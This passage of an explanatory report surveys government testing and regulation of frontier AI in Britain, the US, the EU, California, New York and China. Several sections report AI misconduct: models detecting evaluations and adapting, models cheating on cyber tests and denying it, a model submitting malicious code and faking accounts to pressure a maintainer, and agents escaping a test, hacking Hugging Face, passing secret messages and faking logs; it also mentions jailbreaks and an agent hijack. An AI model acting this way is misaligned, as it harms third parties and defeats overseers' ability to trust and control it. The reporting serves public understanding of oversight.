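- CAISI gives the company its findings, which may lead to "voluntary product improvements".

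CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that companies had not released.

UK AISI works in a similar way. It says it has used the computing power that went into a model as a rough guide to which models deserve attention, but accepts that this could miss dangerous systems. It tests models before release where companies agree, and after release to see how they behave in ordinary use.

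The public descriptions are less clear about what testers may publish. Britain's institute releases trends and selected results, sometimes without naming the company, so the public can't always connect a worrying result with a product. Its December 2026 report on monitoring, for example, includes a model known only by the code name DERWENT, and the institute has not disclosed who made it.

Neither institute's testing role gives it the power to stop a release. AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's science and technology ministry. NIST's announcement mentions no right to delay or block a model. When the US government wanted to hold models back in June 2026, it used export controls.

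### Fixes that followed a test

In one of the clearest cases, which OpenAI described in September 2025, CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for the user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI could take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The product was already on the market, so the test improved a safeguard but did not affect the release.

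Anthropic gave a similar account the same month. It said government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards because patching that one method would have left the underlying weakness in place.

Jailbreaks have also become harder to find. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government statement. The testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tested. Their feedback probably contributed to the improvement, but companies also have their own reasons to prevent jailbreaks.

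These cases are good evidence that testing finds problems that companies then fix, but weak evidence of state control, because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to fix the flaws and could do so without cancelling anything. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a finished, profitable model because AISI or CAISI advised it to.

### When access comes late

At Britain's first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). In the United States, CAISI's agreement with Google DeepMind came 21 months after its first agreements, and neither announcement included Meta.

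Access can also be too brief or too narrow to be much use. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that some outside testers were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they once had. Several groups often had to share one connection with a usage cap, which they reached before finishing larger tests. The article covers private testers as well as government ones, and CAISI's position may be better, but both kinds of tester depend on companies' willingness to give access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." A tester who publishes something embarrassing may get less access to the next model.

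### Models that suspect a test

A government test is useful only if the model behaves much the same way outside it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, suggests that this is increasingly doubtful. In one set of tests before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to a summary of the report by Phoenix Technology, a Chinese news service. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

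In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words to try to distinguish considering the possibility of a test from acting on it. An AI judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published little about how the behaviour changed. The audit's conclusions could still hold if the model only became more careful in its wording, but they would be badly wrong if it avoided sabotage only because it suspected a test.

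How much this matters depends on the kind of test. If testers break a safeguard, they have found a real weakness, whatever the model believed. Tests of ability are more vulnerable, since a model could deliberately do badly if it suspected it was being tested, though a good result would still show that it has the ability. Tests of whether a model would deceive its users or exceed its instructions are the most vulnerable, because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

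Cheating distorts results in the other direction, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can look more skilled at hacking than it is, unless somebody reads through what it did. AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

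Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, then the institute's normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. It has since tightened its security and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

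Most agreements also time tests around public release, so they can miss a model that a company uses only internally, as China's registration rules can. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. CAISI's work on unreleased models may close part of this gap, but only where a company chooses to share them.

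### A cheap form of oversight

The sums are small for governments. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI in 2023, and the institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute, now CAISI. If CAISI had received that much every year, its first 40 evaluations would have cost no more than about $440,000 each on average, and probably less, because it also does other work. Its small budget may limit what it can find, since the tests are becoming more expensive. A single unpublished software flaw, which testers may need for a realistic hacking exercise, can sell for $50,000 to $100,000.

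Companies provide staff time and computing power, and take the risk of letting others use a model without its safeguards. Testing probably delays a release only briefly, since testers who get only days or weeks can't hold it up for longer, and they may not delay it at all if the company is still doing its own final checks. By comparison, registering a chatbot in Beijing took an average of two months in early 2026, even after officials had sped up the process.

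## Binding duties in the European Union, California and New York, 2024 to 2026

Some of what developers promised in Washington and Seoul has since become law. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 require the largest developers to explain in writing how they manage severe risks and to report serious accidents. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

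### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Each must document its model, give technical information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on companies whose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, about half of what outsiders think GPT-4 took. The company must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing one.

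The authority to add models matters because some good models are trained with much less computing power than the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active weights multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

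The maker of a model with systemic risk must:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a risk framework and send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. They report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten.

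Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. The Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects these companies to comply with the code's three chapters in another way.

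### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

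An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act, but not the AI Office's new powers over frontier developers. Rules for "high-risk" uses now start in December 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is part of a product the EU already regulates. The law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The powers matter most when a company is reluctant. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO, an American radio station. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos, had raised concerns about hacking. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported a Commission spokesperson as saying that after August the AI Office would "ensure to receive" access if it needed it. The Commission has not announced that it has used its power to obtain access.

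It may also lack the staff to use its powers often. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). UK AISI, which has no comparable powers, is much larger.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that requires neither and took effect in January 2026.

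SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

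The law also covers models that only the company's own staff use, which China's registration rules do not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the summaries are confidential and cover only what the company decides to assess.

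No public body sets the standard a framework must meet. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers need only say whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer can lawfully publish a weak framework, but commits an offence if it breaks the commitments in it. It may also revise the framework if it publishes the change and the reason within 30 days. Developers therefore have a reason to replace "will" with "may" in their frameworks, as xAI had already done in its voluntary one.

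The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Contractors lost their protection, although developers often use them to test models. An engineer who finds a problem by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

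### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The table compares the three laws.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
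| Compute threshold for the main duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million |
| Risk framework | Under the code, goes to the AI Office | Public | Public |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
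| Whistleblowers | General EU protection, plus an AI Office channel | Special protection for some safety staff | No special section; general state law applies |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois has since adopted a similar law. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so any gap in that definition affects all three laws.

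### The largest fine against a year's revenue

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. The largest European fine would be 3% of that, or about $390 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.008% of that revenue, or about 40 minutes' worth. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation is roughly two hours' worth.

California could charge several violations at once, but even 80 would cost $80 million, or 0.6% of revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed $10 million per violation. In 2021, Alibaba paid a fine equal to 4% of its domestic sales.

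A developer would probably fear an order to withdraw a model from the EU more than a fine. If Europe supplies more than 3% of the company's revenue, which seems very likely, losing that market for a year would cost more than the maximum fine. California's law has no equivalent power, so its effect depends more on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid a lawsuit.

### A hack that may not have been reportable

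In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Three of the law's four types of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. Even the theft of a model's weights isn't reportable unless somebody gets hurt. The fourth type has three conditions, all of which must hold:

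- The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions arguable and the third the hardest to meet. The evidence of deception became stronger later in August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The risk condition remained doubtful because the damage was limited. As legislators wrote the reporting duty, people must know how serious an event is before the state can ask for the information needed to determine its seriousness.

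OpenAI published its account voluntarily and gave outside researchers access, but the researchers could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. A regulator with the power to demand records could have examined that period too.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers the hack and a similar Anthropic case, in which a model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The dispute probably arises because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a serious incident also depends largely on harm.

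The Commission at least knew about both cases. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's hack from a company blog post. Foo (2026) reported that Commission officials contradicted him, saying both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. The officials were in a better position to know, though companies can control a private briefing more easily than a formal report.

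### Requests, an investigation and a lawsuit

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The requests went to more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Makers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

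OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were harder to monitor. These requests are the clearest difference so far from voluntary testing, because a company that refuses or gives misleading information can be fined. The companies' answers are not public.

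Large developers have published frameworks under SB 53, including Anthropic, which released its framework shortly before the law took effect. Incident reports go to the state confidentially, so outsiders can't count them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation of a violation in February 2026. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards didn't apply in this case. California's justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The published framework let an outside group compare the company's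 conduct with a specific promise, but vague wording can still protect the company.

After the Hugging Face hack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI and subpoenaed the company for information. He sued it on 16 November. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored its own policies and misled the public. He counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

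The announcement of the suit cites public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law but doesn't mention SB 53. The state's strongest action against a frontier developer so far therefore appears to rest on laws much older and broader than SB 53. A court can also order a company to stop a nuisance, which could change how OpenAI tests its models far more than a $1 million fine would.

As of early December 2026, no regulator had announced a penalty on a frontier developer under the AI Act or SB 53. The lack of EU penalties means little, because the Commission had been able to impose them for only four months. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, came two years after it opened the case. By contrast, China's market regulator took less than four months to fine Alibaba. In California, eleven months without a penalty is weak evidence that companies complied,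 because the reporting threshold is high and their frameworks are loosely worded.

### California considers stricter rules

OpenAI opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it supported two new state laws on AI auditing. The change might reflect fear of a less predictable response, or confidence that OpenAI could meet the rules more easily than its rivals.

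California's two AI auditing laws will take time to work. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI safety. The other requires a register of auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

On 18 November, advisers proposed going much further, in recommendations Newsom had requested. Under their plan, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards and require independent checks both during training and before release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

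### Federal attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would need to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

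SB 53 was still in force at the start of December 2026, and Congress had passed no law to replace it. In September, a bipartisan group of 25 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate frontier AI while letting states keep stricter laws. The Democrats' victory in both chambers in November makes a simple ban on state regulation less likely in the next Congress, but a compromise in which a federal law replaces some state duties is still possible.

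Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can recognise federal reporting rules that are equivalent or stricter, according to the text published by CounselStack. A developer could then meet the state's duty to report incidents by following the federal rules.

### What public rules cost and what they offer

There appears to be no reliable public estimate of what these duties cost a frontier developer, but the direct expense is probably small. A hundred compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about 0.4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The same expense would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, which is one reason the American laws have a revenue threshold.

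Conflicting rules could raise developers' costs. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. California, New York and Illinois use identical definitions, which reduces this problem, but a developer may still have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

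Europeans have also waited for some products. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU until the end of February 2025. Meta withheld its Llama models that understand images from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Both cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Meta's main dispute was over privacy law, and OpenAI also delayed Sora in Britain, where the Act doesn't apply. These cases are evidence that European technology rules as a whole can delay products, but not that the frontier duties have done so.

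Supporters of disclosure laws argue that governments need better evidence before they write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, recommends letting companies design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. So far, SB 53 has done more to give companies that freedom than to have their claims checked. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law makes companies disclose their intentions without verifying what they do. An open letter to EU leaders in November made a similar complaint about the AI Act, whose most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

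Companies also benefit when they can read and contest the rules. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI argued the law would destroy its trade secrets. Lawsuits like this can delay a useful rule for years, but they force officials to defend their demands in public.

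## Travel limits on Chinese AI staff, 2025 and 2026

China's limits on foreign travel by AI staff have no published text, unlike the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. In early 2025, officials began advising leading researchers and founders not to visit the United States. By the autumn of 2026, some executives and their spouses and children needed permission for any trip abroad. Nearly everything known about these limits comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

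### From advice to permission

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive whom Canada arrested at America's request in 2018. People who did travel had to report in detail on their contacts when they returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

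GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters. The warnings were not a formal ban, but the founder of one major AI start-up reportedly dropped a trip to the United States after such instructions, according to WLS-AM, an American radio station.

In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of important employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave China without approval. NDTV linked this to tighter government control of the company, but The Decoder pointed out that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from the state or from DeepSeek's management. The number of passports held is also unknown, though DeepSeek had only about 130 employees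 at the time.

Bloomberg described a much broader measure on 26 May 2026, in an article republished by The Edge Singapore as *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. According to Bloomberg, government agencies had begun requiring some AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including founders, researchers and executives, to get approval before going abroad. Some engineers in private companies already had to report their travel plans but had not necessarily needed permission.

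On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission to travel too, even for short trips. According to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026), two sources said agencies had already told several people of the requirement, and Beijing reportedly planned to add more names over time. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) noted that Bloomberg did not describe a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether the requirement applied to every listed person's family.

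The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg each reported on the limits independently, and their accounts are consistent. The general pattern is therefore probably right, although details such as the number of people affected remain unknown.

Other outlets retelling Bloomberg's May article seem to have changed who had to hand over their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites the article and says that researchers at several companies had to give their passports to their employers. Bloomberg's article says this only of Party officials and executives at state-owned companies. DeepSeek appears to be the only private AI developer for which separate reporting supports the claim.

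### Who needs approval

Bloomberg's sources said that agencies choose people by their importance to the country, not only by seniority or employer. A junior engineer who knows how to keep a very large training run from failing could therefore need permission to travel when a more senior sales executive does not.

No public account names the agency that approves a trip, or explains how long approval takes, what would justify a refusal or how to appeal. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. The request to the ministry doesn't establish that it runs the system.

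Travel approval requirements are much older in the state sector. Government employees must often hand in their passports for "safekeeping" and need official approval to get them back. According to Human Rights Watch, the practice began with senior officials and later spread to lower-level staff, including those at schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities say it prevents corruption and leaks of state secrets. Nuclear scientists and prominent academics have also faced travel limits for years.

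The family requirement has a recent precedent in the rare earths industry, where China dominates processing of the metals. After senior executives left state-owned producers in 2025, authorities in parts of the country tested controls on staff and their families. Relatives of core staff had to apply well before travelling abroad, and employees in key posts had to tell the Party organisation if their children planned to study overseas. Some staff could not work for a similar foreign company for three years after leaving their jobs, according to Asia Times (2026).

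### Travel approval and exit bans

A travel approval rule requires staff to get permission before each trip. An exit ban is an official decision that a named person may not leave China, and border officers enforce it. Holding someone's passport can have much the same effect as a ban, but an employer can do it without a formal decision by the state.

| | Travel approval | Passport held by employer | Exit ban |
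|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government agencies that no report has named | The company, perhaps on official instructions | A state authority with the legal power to do so |
| Who is affected | Listed AI staff and some of their relatives | Key research staff at DeepSeek | A named person |
| Published legal basis | None specific to AI staff | None specific to AI staff | Exit and Entry Administration Law; State Council Order 841 |
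| Effect at the border | Unclear for someone who travels without permission | The person has no passport to show | Officers refuse to let the person leave |

The main legal power is Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which lets authorities block the departure of citizens who "may endanger national security or interests". The article does not define what counts as a danger. Article 13 of the Passport Law lets officials refuse a passport to someone whose departure they think would harm national security or cause major losses to the national interest.

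State Council Order 841, a newer regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, applies Article 12(5) more directly to technology. Its Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to bar a citizen from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Some other exit bans in the order last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit.

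The order does not give officials a general power to approve trips by AI staff. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write that it creates no new exit-approval system and that authorities may not bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. They also distinguish an exit ban from an organisation requiring internal approval or holding a person's passport. Ignoring the internal procedure is generally an internal administrative matter, while border officers act only after a competent authority has notified them. They make this point about public officials, but similar reasoning would seem to apply to a private company.

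If this reading is right, Order 841 can't be the basis for requiring every listed researcher, let alone a researcher's child, to ask permission before a holiday. Officials could still threaten to use the broad wording of Article 12(5) against anyone who left without asking. That threat might be enough to make people ask, since few would risk finding out at the airport whether officials meant it.

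The order probably matters more for making the power to stop people from leaving explicit than for creating it. Asia Times reported observers as saying that authorities could previously stop someone from leaving only during a criminal investigation, but Article 12(5) was already broader. Two founders of the AI company Manus were reportedly under exit bans months before the order took effect, during a review of the company's sale. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises on export controls, sees the order as giving such bans a clear legal basis.

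Article 6 requires the authority to tell people in writing why they can't leave and how they can seek redress, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials who restrict an AI researcher on security grounds could easily use this exception. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how widely China applies the rules only after actual cases, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

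### Sending engineers abroad

China has also restricted companies that send technical staff overseas. State Council Order 837, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first administrative regulation to set systematic rules for mainland investors operating abroad.

China does not allow companies to get round a ban on exporting technology by posting engineers overseas, giving technical guidance across the border or training foreign staff. The restriction covers such activities "in relation to prohibited exports", as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

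A Chinese developer that opened an office in Singapore could still send salespeople there, or engineers who work only with technology that can be freely exported. But it could not send an engineer to reproduce a prohibited algorithm there, even if nobody carried a file across the border. Song and Guan advise companies to consider conversations and remote computer access too, because these might transfer controlled technology.

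Order 837 regulates investors, so it doesn't clearly cover an engineer who resigns and joins a foreign company. Article 4 of Order 841 could apply if the move involved a breach of export or technology-trade rules. Neither order makes it an offence merely to have skill in training AI models and want to work abroad. A travel-approval list can restrict people in that position because officials can add them before any violation.

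### What the limits can keep in China

These limits can probably keep a listed person in the country quite reliably, since the state controls the border and can withhold a passport. They are less reliable at keeping information there, because a researcher who can't leave can still publish a paper or talk to a foreign colleague online. DeepSeek and Moonshot also release model weights that anyone abroad can download.

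The limits are more useful for keeping knowledge that isn't in a paper or the weights. An experienced engineer may know which training methods failed, how the laboratory prepared its data and why it chose one design over another. A foreign competitor could gain a lot by hiring that engineer, and a travel limit makes that harder. It does much less to stop the engineer from moving to another Chinese laboratory, which would keep the knowledge in China.

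Control over travel might give officials some influence over a founder's other decisions, particularly if it also covered the founder's family. But travel limits don't regulate what a laboratory trains or releases, and no public case shows officials granting or refusing permission to travel in order to change a model.

### Little evidence on who has stayed or left

There is no public count of listed people, applications, approvals or refusals. The clearest reported change in behaviour is still the founder's decision to drop a visit to America in early 2025, when officials were only giving advice. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, also declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*. He may have declined because of official advice or because he was busy.

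The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This is weak evidence about the effect of China's limits, because the figure does not separate Chinese researchers from others and the period begins eight years before the first reports of China's travel advice. American immigration policy and better jobs in China could also have reduced migration.

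Conference attendance would be a better measure, though an imperfect one. Researchers could compare how often authors from Chinese AI companies presented their papers in person before and after May 2026, and do the same for Chinese authors in fields without travel limits. If only the AI authors stopped coming, the need for travel approval would be a plausible explanation. Conferences outside the United States would be a better test, because the United States may refuse a visa to a researcher whose trip Beijing has approved.

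Departures are harder to study. The list is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether someone who emigrated was on it. If few leading researchers leave, the limits may be working, or the ones who stayed may never have wanted to go.

### An incentive to leave early

The limits may encourage some of the best young researchers to leave China before they become important enough to list. A student can still go abroad for a doctorate or a first job, but after a few years at DeepSeek or Alibaba might need permission for a short holiday abroad. Bloomberg raised the possibility of such early departures in May, and heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also suggests that Chinese companies could become less attractive employers.

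Travel limits let the state keep today's senior engineers immediately. If the limits also deter students from joining Chinese laboratories, that loss would take years to show. The best early sign would be where Chinese AI graduates take their first jobs, compared with graduates in fields where they don't expect travel limits.

Chinese researchers already working abroad also have reason for caution, since taking a job at home could mean losing the freedom to leave again. Under Order 841, officials can bar citizens from leaving for up to three years if they return after illegal conduct abroad that harmed national security or interests. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) emphasises that embassies and provincial governments can help judge what someone did overseas. Most researchers would have nothing to fear under a narrow reading of this rule, but they can't know how narrowly officials will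 read it.

China also offers researchers strong reasons to return. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing, when he faced suspicion in America. He moved before the current limits, so his case doesn't show whether a similar offer would still succeed. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, said in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

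Missed trips also make collaboration harder. Researchers often find collaborators in unplanned conversations, although two laboratories can run a joint project by video. Safety work could also suffer if the people who understand China's strongest models can't meet foreign colleagues to discuss accidents or tests.

An engineer can weigh travel limits against the salary before accepting a job, but the engineer's family has less choice, and a child has none. An example from the state sector gives some idea of the personal burden. South China Morning Post's *China’s expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers* describes a junior official at a finance ministry who in 2011 promised his new wife a trip to a different country every year, a promise he could never keep.

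### Clearances and export licences in the West

Western governments also restrict travel by people who know secrets. Americans with security clearances generally have to report foreign trips, and some need approval in advance. These conditions are similar in form to the Chinese requirement, but clearance holders agreed to them when they took the clearance, the main rules are public, and they can travel if they give up the job, although they must still keep the secrets.

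American export law can also restrict what foreign employees see at work. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence. The rule can keep an engineer off a project, but it doesn't stop the engineer from leaving the country.

Most researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind are ordinarily free to quit and work elsewhere. Any confidentiality agreements they have signed limit what they can disclose, not where they can live. This gives Western governments less power to keep know-how at home, but it also helps Western laboratories recruit, because foreign researchers can accept a job without giving up the right to leave.

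The Australian Institute of International Affairs opposes copying China's controls but would accept some milder limits. It suggests that governments could reasonably ask people whose training in strategic fields is publicly funded to accept a cooling-off period before certain new jobs, repay training costs or report later employment. These conditions could discourage some moves, and people would know about them before accepting the money.

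## The Manus sale, foreign money and the state's vote in DeepSeek, 2026

In 2026 China made the American company Meta give up Manus, an AI company it had bought for about $2 billion. Officials barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China before ordering the sale undone. A few weeks after that order, a state fund got a vote in DeepSeek in return for a small investment. Both cases concern who may own a Chinese AI company, and they are better documented than the limits on researchers' travel because sales and share purchases usually leave records.

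### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

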